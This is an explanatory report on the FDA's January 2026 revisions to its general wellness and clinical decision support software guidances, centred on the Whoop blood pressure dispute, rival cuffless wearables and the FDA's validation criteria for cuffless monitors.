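# The FDA's January 2026 easing of oversight for AI wearables and clinical decision-support software

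## The two guidances and the law behind them

On January 6, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised two guidance documents. *General Wellness: Policy for Low Risk Devices* covers consumer products such as fitness trackers, smart rings and sleep apps. *Clinical Decision Support Software* covers programs that help clinicians decide how to care for patients. The new versions let companies sell more of these products, including many that rely on artificial intelligence, without FDA review.

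A guidance document explains how the FDA currently interprets and applies the law. It binds neither the agency nor the public, and a company may use another approach if it satisfies the statute. Companies still study guidance closely because it is the best available sign of which products the FDA will take action against. Neither of the two guidances changed the underlying statute, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

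### What makes a product a medical device

Whether a product is legally a device depends largely on its intended use. *General Wellness* (2019), the previous version of the FDA's wellness guidance, quotes the statutory definition, under which a device is an instrument, machine, implant or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. An article intended to affect the structure or any function of the body also counts. The product doesn't have to be complicated or dangerous. The definition covers pacemakers, tongue depressors and medical software, as the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026) points out.

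Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use, which the FDA infers from the company's claims and the product's labelling, interface and functions. A company that says its meal-logging app helps people keep a healthy weight is making a wellness claim, but if it says the app treats obesity, it has described a medical device. Similarly, a computer game sold to improve concentration is a wellness product, but the same game sold to diagnose or treat autism is not, even if the code is identical. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) applies the same reasoning to hardware, so an activity monitor that measures something physiological is not a medical device unless its maker intends or markets it for a medical purpose.

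This gives companies considerable control over their own legal position, since they write the claims. The extent of that control came into dispute in 2025, when the FDA told the wearables company Whoop that a blood-pressure estimate is medical however the company markets it.

The agency also judges software one function at a time. A product can combine device and non-device functions, and an update can change whether it counts as a device. Bass, Berry & Sims describes products that start as record-keeping tools and become devices once their makers add features that analyse data, predict risk or suggest a diagnosis.

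### What a device maker must do

The FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* divides devices into Classes I, II and III, with stricter controls for each higher class. Most Class I devices can be sold without premarket review by the FDA. Most Class II devices need a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), in which the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market. That earlier device must either have been sold before May 28, 1976 or have since been found equivalent by the FDA. The company may not sell its device until it receives the FDA's letter. The FDA calls this clearance, and it is based on a comparison with an older product rather than on new evidence that the device helps patients.

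Most Class III devices, which carry the highest risk, need premarket approval, and the company must submit clinical data to support its claims. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices with no comparable older product can use another route, De Novo classification.

A device maker still has duties after premarket review. It must register its establishment with the FDA every year, list its devices and follow labelling rules. It must also run a quality management system covering design, manufacture, packaging, storage and servicing, which FDA inspectors can examine. Since February 2, 2026, the rules for these systems have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. The maker must also report incidents in which its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, along with certain malfunctions.

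None of these duties apply to a product outside the device rules. If a wellness app's wrong reading contributes to a serious injury, the device rules do not require the company to tell the FDA, so the agency has fewer ways to learn of the problem. The FDA also warns in the wellness guidance that a product covered by the policy has not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective.

Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026) advises companies to keep records showing that their measurements are valid, partly because federal and state consumer-protection laws still apply to misleading products. But those laws do not require a check before a product goes on sale.

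### The two exclusions Congress wrote in 2016

By the early 2010s, regulators had to apply a definition of a device written for instruments and implants to phone apps and electronic health records. Congress responded in the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o) to the device statute on December 13, 2016. It excludes five kinds of software function from the definition of a device. Three are largely irrelevant to this report: administrative support for a health care facility, electronic patient records, and the storage, transfer and display of data. The January 2026 guidances deal with the other two.

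One is software intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", which section 520(o)(1)(B) excludes provided that it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing, treating, mitigating or curing a disease or other condition. FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA's Regulation of Software* notes that the FDA had not been actively regulating such software, so Congress was largely writing existing practice into law.

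The exclusion for clinical decision support (CDS) software, in section 520(o)(1)(E), is more intricate. A software function escapes the device definition only if it meets four criteria:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (one that tests samples such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
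2. Its maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. Its maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a clinician about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. Its maker intends it to let that clinician independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the clinician need not rely primarily on them when making a diagnosis or treatment decision about an individual patient.

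"Clinician" here stands for the statute's "health care professional", which the FDA reads broadly enough to include pharmacists, social workers and technicians as well as doctors and nurses. The agency calls software that meets all four criteria non-device CDS. Software that fails any one of them remains within the device definition, and each criterion contains wording that is open to dispute. Congress did not say what a "pattern" is or when someone has had a real chance to review the basis for a recommendation, so in practice much depends on how the FDA reads these phrases.

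The exclusion does not cover software that meets the statutory test for Class III, the highest-risk device class. Congress also let the government bring an excluded function back under device law if it finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The government must first give notice and take comments.

The Cures Act also requires a report every two years on the risks and benefits of the excluded software. The FDA published one in December 2024. On July 14, 2026, it asked the public for evidence to inform the next report, with comments due by August 13. According to Bass, Berry & Sims, its topics of interest included user training, alert fatigue and over-reliance on software. These reports give the agency some information about products it does not regulate, but they depend heavily on what developers and hospitals choose to submit.

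### "Not a device" and "a device the FDA leaves alone"

A product that is not a medical device is legally quite different from a medical device on which the FDA has decided not to enforce the rules, although a shopper sees no difference. Much of the January 2026 change falls in the second group.

The wellness guidance gives an example of software that is not a device: a function that plays music to "soothe and relax" a person and to "manage stress". The company makes no claim about any disease, and Congress has excluded such software from the definition of a device, so the FDA cannot require a 510(k) for it.

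A program might recommend one specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA interprets the third criterion as excluding software that gives a single specific output, so this program does not qualify as non-device CDS. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria, a policy known as enforcement discretion. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides from an FDA webinar, places the antibiotic program under this policy because it meets every criterion except the third.

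A few words of marketing can move a product from one group to the other. The FDA's online questionnaire for developers, *Is the Software Function Intended For Maintaining or Encouraging a Healthy Lifestyle*, classifies a lifestyle app unrelated to any disease as "likely not a device". Suppose the company then claims that the healthy habits the app encourages "may help to reduce the risk of" type 2 diabetes. If the app is low risk, the result changes to say that the FDA likely intends to exercise enforcement discretion, even though the app itself is the same.

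For many wellness products, the FDA declines to say whether they are devices. Under its policy, it does not plan to examine whether a low-risk general wellness product is a device or, if so, whether the company follows the device rules. This matters for wearables because the statutory exclusion covers only software, and a wristband is hardware with a sensor. In the guidance, the FDA states that the music player, exercise log and food diary it uses as examples are not device functions. It does not say the same of a wristband it describes later, which reports blood pressure among other things. It concludes only that the wristband can be a low-risk general wellness product, which is enough to bring it under the policy.

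An exclusion is harder to undo than enforcement discretion. Undoing it requires Congress to amend the statute or the government to go through the notice-and-comment procedure just described. Enforcement discretion states only what the FDA currently intends, and a later commissioner can withdraw it. A company that relies on it may still be selling a product that is legally a device, and could need clearance for that product if the policy changes.

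### How the guidances developed

The FDA's webinar slides give the dates of each version of the two guidances. *Refresh on General Wellness* (Roberts and Deoras, 2026) covers the wellness guidance, and the slides by Faruq and Deoras cover the one on decision support.

| Date | Wellness guidance | Decision-support guidance |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2015 | Draft | |
| July 29, 2016 | First final version | |
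| December 2017 | | First draft |
| September 2019 | Revised final version (September 27) | Revised draft |
| September 2022 | | First final version |
| January 6, 2026 | Revised final version | Revised final version |

In its wellness guidance, which is older than the Cures Act, the FDA announced that it would leave low-risk wellness products alone. It revised the text in 2019 to account for the exclusion that Congress had since written. According to Roberts and Deoras, the stated purpose of the 2026 version was to clarify how "non-invasive sensing" can count as general wellness. Non-invasive sensing means measuring the body without piercing the skin, for instance by shining light into it.

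The FDA first drafted the decision-support guidance to interpret the Cures Act, and found it much harder to settle. The first final version came nearly six years after the statute, and Ropes & Gray describes each version up to 2022 as a substantial overhaul of the one before. The 2026 version keeps the 2022 approach but makes specific changes, the most important being the allowance for single recommendations. The FDA reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction.

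The FDA also withdrew its guidance adopting international principles for the clinical evaluation of medical software on the same day, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026). Oddly, the decision-support guidance still lists a document on that subject, now hosted by the international forum that wrote it, among the existing policies the FDA intends to be consistent with.

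### The announcement of January 6

Marty Makary, who was then FDA commissioner and has since resigned, presented the two documents at the Consumer Electronics Show (CES), an annual technology trade fair in Las Vegas. CES's *Marty Makary* lists a twenty-minute session titled "A New Era of Digital Health". He also posted a video on X and gave an interview to Fox Business the same day. The FDA had already issued both documents as final, without a round of public comment.

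Makary emphasised AI. "There's an AI revolution," he said in the video, quoted in MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*, and he promised that the guidances would "promote more innovation with AI and medical devices". *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports more sober official aims, which were to give developers more flexibility and predictability while continuing to regulate medical-grade products.

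He criticized both of the older texts. On wearables, the FDA had allowed wellness products to show pulse rate and blood oxygen but not certain other measurements, and The Daily Upside's *Wearable Wellness Devices Dominate CES as FDA Loosens Rules* quotes him on this: "It didn't always make a lot of sense from the outside." On decision support, he said the 2022 guidance had pushed developers to build "dumber software" to avoid the device rules. He predicted that removing that incentive would bring "hundreds of millions of dollars of investment off the sidelines". He offered no evidence for the figure in the remarks that Ropes & Gray reports, but the incentive is plausible. If a program that gives one answer needs clearance and a program that lists three does not, a company has a reason to list three even when it knows two are poor.

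He went further in the interview. Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* reports that he said a device or program "simply providing information" can do so without FDA regulation, provided only that companies don't claim it is medical grade. Asked whether such wearables are accurate, he answered, "let's let the market decide". He also argued that a one-time stamp of approval suits software badly because software keeps improving after it is approved.

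Anyone who relied on those sentences as a statement of the rules would get into trouble. A program that detects a stroke and alerts a doctor only provides information, but the FDA still treats it as a device. The wellness guidance sets six conditions for products that use non-invasive sensing, and avoiding medical claims is only part of what they require. Ropes & Gray noticed a similar gap between the speech and the rules. Makary described an AI tool that helps a doctor with colonoscopy images and said the FDA would not stop a doctor who finds it useful, but software that analyzes medical images plainly fails the first criterion. The firm wondered whether such remarks signaled further guidance or only where the agency would focus its enforcement. A company would be unwise to rely on them until the FDA puts them in writing.

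Makary presented the two documents as the start of a larger effort, saying that the FDA was working on a new regulatory framework for AI and would cut its guidances on software and digital health by half or more. His plan had three parts: deregulate low-risk products, write guidance that anticipates future AI products, and put more weight on monitoring after sale, using large data sets. Deregulation would make that monitoring harder, because the duty to report injuries no longer applies to a product that leaves the device rules, and the FDA would have to find its data on that product elsewhere.

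One political factor behind the announcement was the Trump administration's wish to deregulate AI. *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026), an analysis by the law firm Polsinelli, connects the guidances to this wish and cites a December 11, 2025 executive order on a national policy framework for AI. KFF Health News' *FDA Introduces New Rules For Wearables And AI-Enabled Devices* carries a summary from the news outlet STAT, which likewise wrote that the FDA was following through on the administration's promises.

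The other strand was health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s enthusiasm for wearables. Fierce Healthcare's *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market* places the change within his department's "Make America Healthy Again" agenda and quotes his post on X that wearables "have, for too long, been tied up in red tape". Kennedy added that they could help people avoid chronic disease and expensive treatment. His claim about health outcomes goes further than the guidance, in which the FDA disclaims any finding that these products work.

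The two guidances hardly mention AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) wrote in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither specifically mentions it, which is nearly right. The wellness guidance never uses the term, and the decision-support guidance uses it once, under the fourth criterion. There, "AI/ML techniques" (ML is machine learning) appear with expert panels and statistical modelling in a list of methods that might underlie a recommendation. The decision-support guidance also describes an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites without calling it AI.

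Neither guidance sets a separate test for AI. A large language model that advises doctors must meet the same four criteria as a program that looks up a printed guideline, and a wristband that estimates blood pressure with a neural network must meet the same conditions as one that uses a simple formula.

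## A wristband that estimates blood pressure

Whoop, a Boston company, sells a screenless wristband that tracks heart rate, sleep and recovery. The FDA treated the band as a wellness product until May 2025, when Whoop added a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, according to The Boston Globe's *Whoop fights FDA over regulation of blood pressure tool* (2025). That July, the agency told Whoop that the feature was a medical device and that selling it without authorization broke the law. In June 2026, it told Whoop that it would not act against the feature. Between the two letters, the FDA issued its new wellness guidance and Whoop made some changes to the app that it describes as purely visual.

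### How the band gets a number

A standard monitor inflates a cuff around the upper arm until the blood stops flowing, then lets the air out and records the pressures at which the flow returns. This gives two numbers in millimetres of mercury (mmHg): systolic pressure, when the heart beats, and diastolic pressure, when it rests. A wristband doesn't squeeze an artery, so it has to infer the pressure, usually by shining light into the skin and recording how much comes back as each pulse of blood passes. The shape and timing of this signal, called a photoplethysmogram, vary with blood pressure but also with other things, such as the stiffness of the wearer's arteries, so the user has to calibrate many of these products with a cuff first.

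After calibration, Whoop's feature estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning from their heart rate, the variation between heartbeats and the pattern of blood flow during sleep. Whoop says it trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and then validated the results against clinical readings. Its public explanation includes no error figures.

### The warning letter

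The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated July 14, followed two meetings and a written defence from Whoop, which changed neither side's position. Whoop had designed the feature to estimate blood pressure, and the FDA wrote that such an estimate is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension" (low and high blood pressure). The agency therefore concluded from the design that Whoop intended the feature for diagnosis, despite its disclaimers to users.

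The FDA had some support for its position. It had cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels never mention hypertension, and it considered Whoop's feature to have the same purpose. It also cited Whoop's website, which listed the feature as an example of "medical-grade health & performance insights", and the app, which showed the reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge that marked a target range. The agency added that some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension, which it took as proof that the disclaimers did not work.

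Whoop had argued that the 2016 exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software covered the feature. The FDA answered that software tied to diagnosing hypertension could not be "unrelated" to disease. It also argued that the feature did not "maintain" or "encourage" a healthy lifestyle, because Whoop suggested a causal link between blood pressure and factors such as poor sleep. This second argument is hard to follow, since nearly every fitness tracker is marketed on a link between a measurement and how its owner feels.

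Finally, the FDA said that even a wellness claim would not exempt the feature from oversight, because estimating blood pressure is "not a low-risk function". Hypertension often has no symptoms, so a person with the condition who gets falsely low readings from the band may believe their blood pressure is normal. If a doctor then measures a high value, both may attribute it to white coat hypertension, a rise in blood pressure caused by nerves in the clinic. Treatment may then come late or never, which could lead to a stroke, a heart attack or kidney failure.

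These are separate claims, one about what the law covers and one about how much harm a wrong number does, and critics mostly attacked the legal one. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called the letter aggressive and noted that health secretary Kennedy had told Congress weeks earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables, including Whoop's. Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, pointed out that by the FDA's logic a bathroom scale would be a medical device, because weight is inherently associated with diagnosing obesity. That is a good objection to the legal claim, but it doesn't address the one about harm, because a cheap scale is rarely wrong enough to hide obesity from its owner, who can also see it without a scale.

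### Whoop refuses

Whoop challenged the FDA's arguments in a statement the next day, according to Orrick's *Will FDA’s Warning Letter to WHOOP Put a Chill on Wearables?* (2025). In *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature*, Whoop accused the agency of misreading the Cures Act and said that the app clearly tells members not to use the feature for medical decisions. Elsewhere the company compared the feature with respiratory rate, which wearables have long reported without clearance. It also said that it stood by the feature's accuracy, "which the FDA has not questioned". This was a weak argument, because the FDA would have questioned the accuracy during premarket review, and Whoop was refusing to submit the feature for that review.

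On August 4 Whoop wrote to the agency that "it is not within the FDA's authority to regulate the product", according to Android Central's *Whoop stands firm against FDA pressure over Blood Pressure insights tool*. Ten days later Bloomberg's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that the company would not switch the feature off. Refusing was risky because the FDA had threatened seizure, an injunction and fines. In discussing the company's legal risk, Karow also cites *Rowe v. Whoop*, a federal lawsuit from November 2025.

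Karow had a low opinion of the FDA's legal theory and only a slightly higher one of Whoop's conduct. She thought the phrase "medical-grade" fatally undermined Whoop's claim to be selling wellness. Whoop also bundled the blood pressure feature with its FDA-cleared features in its most expensive membership, which encouraged customers to see them as the same kind of feature. The product also looked rather like a medical device because it needed one for calibration. Karow expected the FDA to hold firm, but after the January guidance came out, she wrote that she had been wrong.

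### What the new guidance permits

The FDA recognizes two kinds of wellness claims. The first mentions no disease and concerns fitness, sleep, stress, weight, mental sharpness, self-esteem or sexual function. The second mentions a chronic disease, but only to say that a healthy choice "may help to reduce the risk of" it or "may help living well with" it. The link between the choice and the disease must be generally accepted, for example in peer-reviewed publications or in statements from an organization such as the American Heart Association. An app can therefore promote exercise by saying that it may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure.

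Both kinds of claim were in the 2019 text. The new part concerns products that use non-invasive sensing, and it names blood pressure as an example. The FDA may treat such a product as a wellness product if its outputs are solely for wellness uses and it meets six conditions:

1. It does not pierce the skin, and nobody implants it.
2. Its technology does not endanger people in the absence of specific regulatory controls.
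3. Its maker does not intend it for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease.
4. Its maker does not intend it to replace a device that the FDA has authorized.
5. Nothing it claims, does or displays prompts or guides a specific clinical action.
6. It does not show values that mimic clinical ones, unless someone has validated them.

A product that passes may show values, ranges, trends and baselines, and may relate them to sleep, activity, stress or recovery. So the FDA now expressly allows the link between blood pressure and sleep that it held against Whoop in 2025.

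The FDA then lists five features, any one of which disqualifies a product, whether it appears in the labelling, the advertising, the interface or the way the product works:

- a reference to a specific disease, a clinical condition or a diagnostic threshold
- an alert or prompt that recommends or requires a specific clinical action
- treatment guidance
- a claim to be clinically accurate, "medical grade", or as good as an authorized device
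- a stated purpose of diagnosing, screening for, monitoring or managing a disease

When a reading falls outside the range "appropriate for general wellness use", the app may tell the user that an evaluation by a health care professional may be helpful. The notification can't name a disease or call the reading abnormal, pathological or diagnostic. It also can't include a clinical threshold, a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation, or be part of continuing alerts meant to manage a disease.

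The product in Illustrative Example 7 of the guidance closely resembles Whoop's band. It is worn on the wrist to assess "activity and recovery" and reports hours slept, sleep quality, pulse rate and blood pressure, the last two from a photoplethysmogram. The FDA concludes that monitoring these measurements doesn't pose the kind of safety risk that would disqualify the product, and that it qualifies if it has "validated values for blood pressure". Any claim that implies a medical or clinical use would disqualify it.

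In practice, the January 2026 policy abandons the FDA's July 2025 theory that blood pressure is inherently diagnostic, under which no wristband could report it for wellness purposes alone. But the FDA never said the theory was legally wrong, and it could later revive it.

The agency also did not explain why it changed its mind about the risk. Its low-risk test mostly concerns physical dangers, such as lasers and radiation, rather than inaccurate readings. But the FDA still recommends asking, as part of that test, whether it actively regulates products of the same type. In 2025 it concluded that it did for Whoop's product, citing its regulation on blood pressure monitors, which remains in force.

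### One band, three app texts

Suppose a company sells a wristband with validated blood pressure estimates, and one morning it estimates a user's blood pressure at 134/84. Now suppose the company changes only the text shown on the phone and keeps the same sensor and algorithm.

| Text in the app | Wellness product? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Estimated blood pressure 134/84. Your 30-day average is 126/79. You slept five hours last night." | Yes | It gives a value and a personal baseline, and relates them to sleep |
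| "Estimated blood pressure 134/84. This is outside your wellness range. An evaluation by a health professional may be helpful." | Yes, if it is not part of continuing alerts to manage a disease | It suggests an evaluation without naming a disease, a threshold or an abnormality |
| "Estimated blood pressure 134/84. Readings of 130/80 or more suggest hypertension. Ask your doctor about treatment." | No | It names a disease, cites a diagnostic threshold and prompts a clinical action |

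Small edits don't fix the last version. If the company deletes the word "hypertension", the message still contains a diagnostic threshold, 130/80, and if it deletes that too, the app still sends the user to a doctor about treatment. Replacing the whole message with "your blood pressure is high" still implies that the reading is abnormal. "Higher than your average" is much safer, because it compares the user with herself. Karow also distinguishes "higher" from "high", and thinks the FDA read Whoop's "higher" as "high".

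It is less clear whether an app may mark the diagnostic threshold with colour alone, for example by turning its gauge orange at 130. The FDA objected to Whoop's coloured gauge in 2025, but the guidance does not mention colours. Karow noted in January that this left developers to guess what is allowed, and that heart-rate zones on other fitness watches use much the same colours.

The user in this example would probably benefit most from the version that labels her reading, which the company cannot show her without clearance. Under US guidelines, high blood pressure starts at 130/80, and a person who doesn't know that may see 134/84 and feel fine. In the rule's defence, a label such as "hypertension" makes an unreliable number sound like a medical finding, and a company can apply for clearance to use it. But the rule restricts only the label and still allows the number, and anyone can look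 up what the number means in a few seconds.

The FDA doesn't say what range is "appropriate for general wellness use", so companies have to choose which reading triggers the notification. A company that sets the trigger at 130 has built a diagnostic threshold into its product, which the list of disqualifying features seems to forbid. If it picks 150 to avoid this, many people with hypertension will never see the message. A reading of 185 gets the same mild wording as one of 151, because "get help now" would recommend a specific clinical action.

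The guidance is also worded inconsistently. The FDA lets wellness products mention high blood pressure when they promote exercise, but a few paragraphs later it disqualifies products that refer to specific diseases. The ban most likely applies only to products that sense something physiological, since it appears in the passage about them. If so, an exercise app can tell its users that activity may reduce the risk of high blood pressure, but a band that estimates blood pressure can't.

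### The closeout letter and the rivals

The FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026), dated June 17, says that because of Whoop's changes, and consistent with the new guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements for the feature "as modified". The letter does not cover other products or later modifications of this one.

The FDA did not list the modifications. A Whoop spokesperson told MedTech Dive that they included new boundaries on the dial, so that nobody would think the feature was sorting blood pressure into clinical categories. The company told Fierce Biotech that the changes were "purely visual" and did not interfere with the feature's benefits. This partly answers the question about colours, but only for Whoop. Other developers know that the boundaries on the old dial were a problem, but they have to guess where acceptable ones would lie.

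SGB Media reports that chief executive Will Ahmed called the letter a "major development" and said many experts had told Whoop that removing the feature was the only way forward. Whoop rejected that advice and won. Other companies will have noticed that it kept an unauthorized product on sale for a year and gave up only some dial markings and the phrase "medical-grade".

On March 31 Samsung (2026), a much larger company, also switched on blood pressure readings for US owners of certain Galaxy Watches. It told Android Authority (2026) that this was a wellness feature, not meant for medical use, and so needed no FDA clearance. Samsung instructs users to rest for at least five minutes with their hands and forearms on a table, then stay still and silent during the measurement. The watch then shows systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and pulse, as a home cuff monitor does, with a note underneath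 that the reading is "for wellness only".

Samsung opened its announcement by saying that 119.9 million American adults had high blood pressure, a figure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that the condition puts people at risk of heart disease and stroke. Read literally, the FDA's guidance would conflict with that statement, because it disqualifies sensing products whose advertising refers to specific diseases and expects marketing communications to stay within the wellness purpose. *Your Galaxy Watch is losing a health feature* (Vivek, 2026) reports that in July Samsung told US users it was replacing another feature, Vascular Load, with one called Blood Pressure Trend, which needs a second device to work.

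Google was more cautious. It began rolling out "blood pressure trends" on September 24 (Li, 2026, *Google rolling out blood pressure & insulin resistance, more on Pixel Watch*). The watch looks at a month of pulse and movement patterns. According to Android Authority, it does not measure blood pressure. Google's *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* labels the feature as general wellness and calls it Vascular Stress in Japan and Mexico.

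The boldest product, the $399 Signal Ring, came from a smaller firm, which promises systolic and diastolic readings without calibration. In July, Vargas (2026) reported in *This smart ring makes a blood pressure promise* that the ring had no FDA clearance and that its maker had not published its clinical results. Vargas advised readers to keep their arm cuffs.

### What counts as validated

Whether a product like the Signal Ring fits the wellness policy depends largely on the word "validated", which the FDA does not define. The agency gives two examples, "manufacturer testing" and "peer-reviewed clinical literature", but sets no limit on error and no minimum number of test subjects, and does not say what the company should compare its readings with. A company does not have to publish its tests or send them to the agency. It could run a poor study on twenty young employees, call the result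 validation, and quite possibly face no objection.

The condition also applies only to values that mimic clinical ones. A company with a weak algorithm can avoid it by dropping mmHg and showing a trend line or a score from 1 to 100, which nobody has to validate. A score that fails to rise when blood pressure rises can also falsely reassure people, and the error is harder to detect because no cuff gives a score to compare it with. One possible defense of the exemption is that users are less likely to take a score to their doctor.

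On January 23, seventeen days after the wellness guidance, the FDA issued a draft of *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices* (2026), which recommends validation tests for companies that do seek clearance. McCarty (2026), in *FDA tackles BP wearables in new draft guidance*, read the draft as an apparent response to sales of unauthorized devices. The FDA says the draft reflects current review practice.

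The draft asks for at least 85 participants aged 21 to 50, and typically at least 85 more for each special group the product will serve, such as people over 50, pregnant women or people with irregular heartbeats. At least a quarter should come from each of three bands of skin tone, which matters for a sensor that uses light. The company compares spot readings with those taken by a trained person using a cuff and stethoscope, and continuous readings with those from a catheter in an artery.

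There are up to three tests, and the company may not pool their results:

- The static test checks accuracy soon after set-up.
- The stability test checks whether the accuracy lasts. If the label promises 28 days between calibrations, the company tests again around day 14 and on day 28.
- The change test checks whether the product notices when blood pressure moves, by at least 15 mmHg systolic or 10 mmHg diastolic from the starting point, in both directions.

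The change test can expose a flaw that the static test would miss. Suppose a band had no sensor and just repeated the number from its last cuff calibration. Minutes after calibration it would appear very accurate, because the wearer's pressure would have hardly changed. If systolic pressure were then 15 mmHg higher for half of the measurements and 15 mmHg lower for the other half, the average error would still be zero, but the errors would have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, nearly twice what the FDA would accept. Real bands have sensors, but any that rely heavily on calibration will share some of this weakness and be less accurate for people whose blood pressure has changed since then.

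The stability test is particularly relevant to Whoop, which describes a "one-time calibration" during set-up, although a notice on its community site recommends regular calibration to keep the feature accurate. Under the draft, a product seeking clearance should state a definite time limit on its label and show that it stays accurate for that long, but a wellness product does not have to do either.

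### How wrong an acceptable reading can be

In each test, the mean error should be within ±5 mmHg, and the standard deviation of the errors should be under 8 mmHg. The mean shows whether the product reads too high or too low overall, and the standard deviation shows how much the error varies from reading to reading. These limits come from the international standard for automatic cuff monitors, so they also apply to home cuffs.

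These limits are looser than they sound. Consider a product with no average error and a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, right at the limit, whose errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). An error of 10 mmHg is then 10/8 = 1.25 standard deviations from the centre. About 10.6% of a normal distribution lies above +1.25 and another 10.6% lies below −1.25, so about 21% of the readings are wrong by more than 10 mmHg. By the same method, about 53% are wrong by more than 5 mmHg.

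A mean error of 5 combined with a standard deviation of 8 would be worse, with about 30% of readings off by more than 10. The draft addresses this with a second criterion that bases the permitted standard deviation on the mean error.

These errors matter a good deal for a user near the diagnostic cutoff. With the same unbiased product, a person whose true systolic pressure is 138 would get a reading below 130 about 16% of the time, and a healthy person at 122 would get one above 130 just as often.

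Makers of wearables can fairly reply that a band takes many readings and a clinic takes few. If the errors are independent from one day to the next, averaging a week of daily readings cuts the standard deviation from 8 mmHg to about 3. But averaging doesn't reduce error that stays the same for a given wearer, and that may be a lot of the total. If a band always reads 12 mmHg low on one woman's wrist, a year of readings will still average 12 mmHg low, and will look steady and convincing. She can't tell from the overall standard deviation which kind of error she has.

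The professional bodies that have looked at these products do not think the evidence is good enough for medical use. *Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Devices* (Parati, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026), a scientific statement for groups within the European Society of Cardiology, does not recommend the devices for clinical decisions because researchers have not sufficiently validated their accuracy. In the United States, the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* lists what is missing before clinics should adopt them, including standard validation protocols, proof that calibration lasts, and evidence linking cuffless readings to patient outcomes. An international standard specifically for cuffless devices was still a committee draft in 2025, according to the references in the American Heart Association's *Letter to the Editor* (2026).

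Neither statement proves that Whoop's or Samsung's readings are inaccurate, and they might be quite good. But shoppers can't tell, and the wellness guidance gives the companies no particular reason to show how accurate the readings are.

### False reassurance and wider awareness

Nearly half of American adults have high blood pressure, according to a figure Samsung quotes, and the condition gives little warning. Hardly anyone puts on a cuff every day, as Android Authority observes, but millions of people already wear a watch. If a band prompts even a small share of undiagnosed people to get a proper measurement, it could do a great deal of good. Cohen, Byfield and colleagues (2025) say the devices could remove barriers to measurement in the American Heart Association's scientific statement, *Cuffless Devices for the Measurement of Blood Pressure*. Parati and colleagues think the devices'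 lower cost could help find hypertension earlier where money is short. The American Heart Association calls the potential advantages theoretical.

Karow asks what harm there is in a person with hypertension getting an idea of their blood pressure, when the next step after a warning sign is probably a proper test. She is mostly right about falsely high readings, which usually lead to no more than some worry and a wasted appointment. But a falsely low reading gives no warning sign, so it doesn't prompt a test. The people at risk are those who would otherwise have bought a cuff or kept an appointment but now think the band is enough. Whether these products help depends on how many such people there are compared with those whom a band prompts to see a doctor. Nobody has shown this, and neither the FDA's 2025 letter nor its 2026 guidance includes any data on it.

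The features that the FDA has cleared suggest that a product's design can shift that balance. Apple's hypertension notification, which Karow lists as cleared in September 2025, gives no readings and needs no calibration. It tracks long-term patterns in the blood vessels and alerts the wearer if they suggest hypertension. A wearer who never gets an alert may still feel falsely safe, but she has no reassuring reading, such as 118/76, to show her doctor. The FDA also cleared a blood pressure monitoring system from Aktiia in 2025. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Clears First Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Ring*, reports that the agency cleared a ring from Happy Health in October 2026 that tracks blood pressure continuously and needs no manual calibration.

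| Product | What the user gets | FDA status |
|---|---|---|
| Whoop Blood Pressure Insights | Daily systolic and diastolic estimate | Not cleared; FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch | Systolic and diastolic reading on demand | Not cleared; sold as wellness |
| Google blood pressure trends | Trend from a month of data, no measurement | Sold as wellness |
| Signal Ring | Systolic and diastolic readings without calibration | Not cleared as of July 2026 |
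| Apple hypertension notification | Alert about possible hypertension, no readings | Cleared |
| Aktiia monitoring system | Blood pressure readings | Cleared |
| Happy Health ring | Continuous readings without calibration | Cleared, according to Yesil |

Apple went through FDA review, so it is allowed to name hypertension, but it doesn't show a blood pressure reading. Samsung shows a reading without FDA review and isn't allowed to say what it means.

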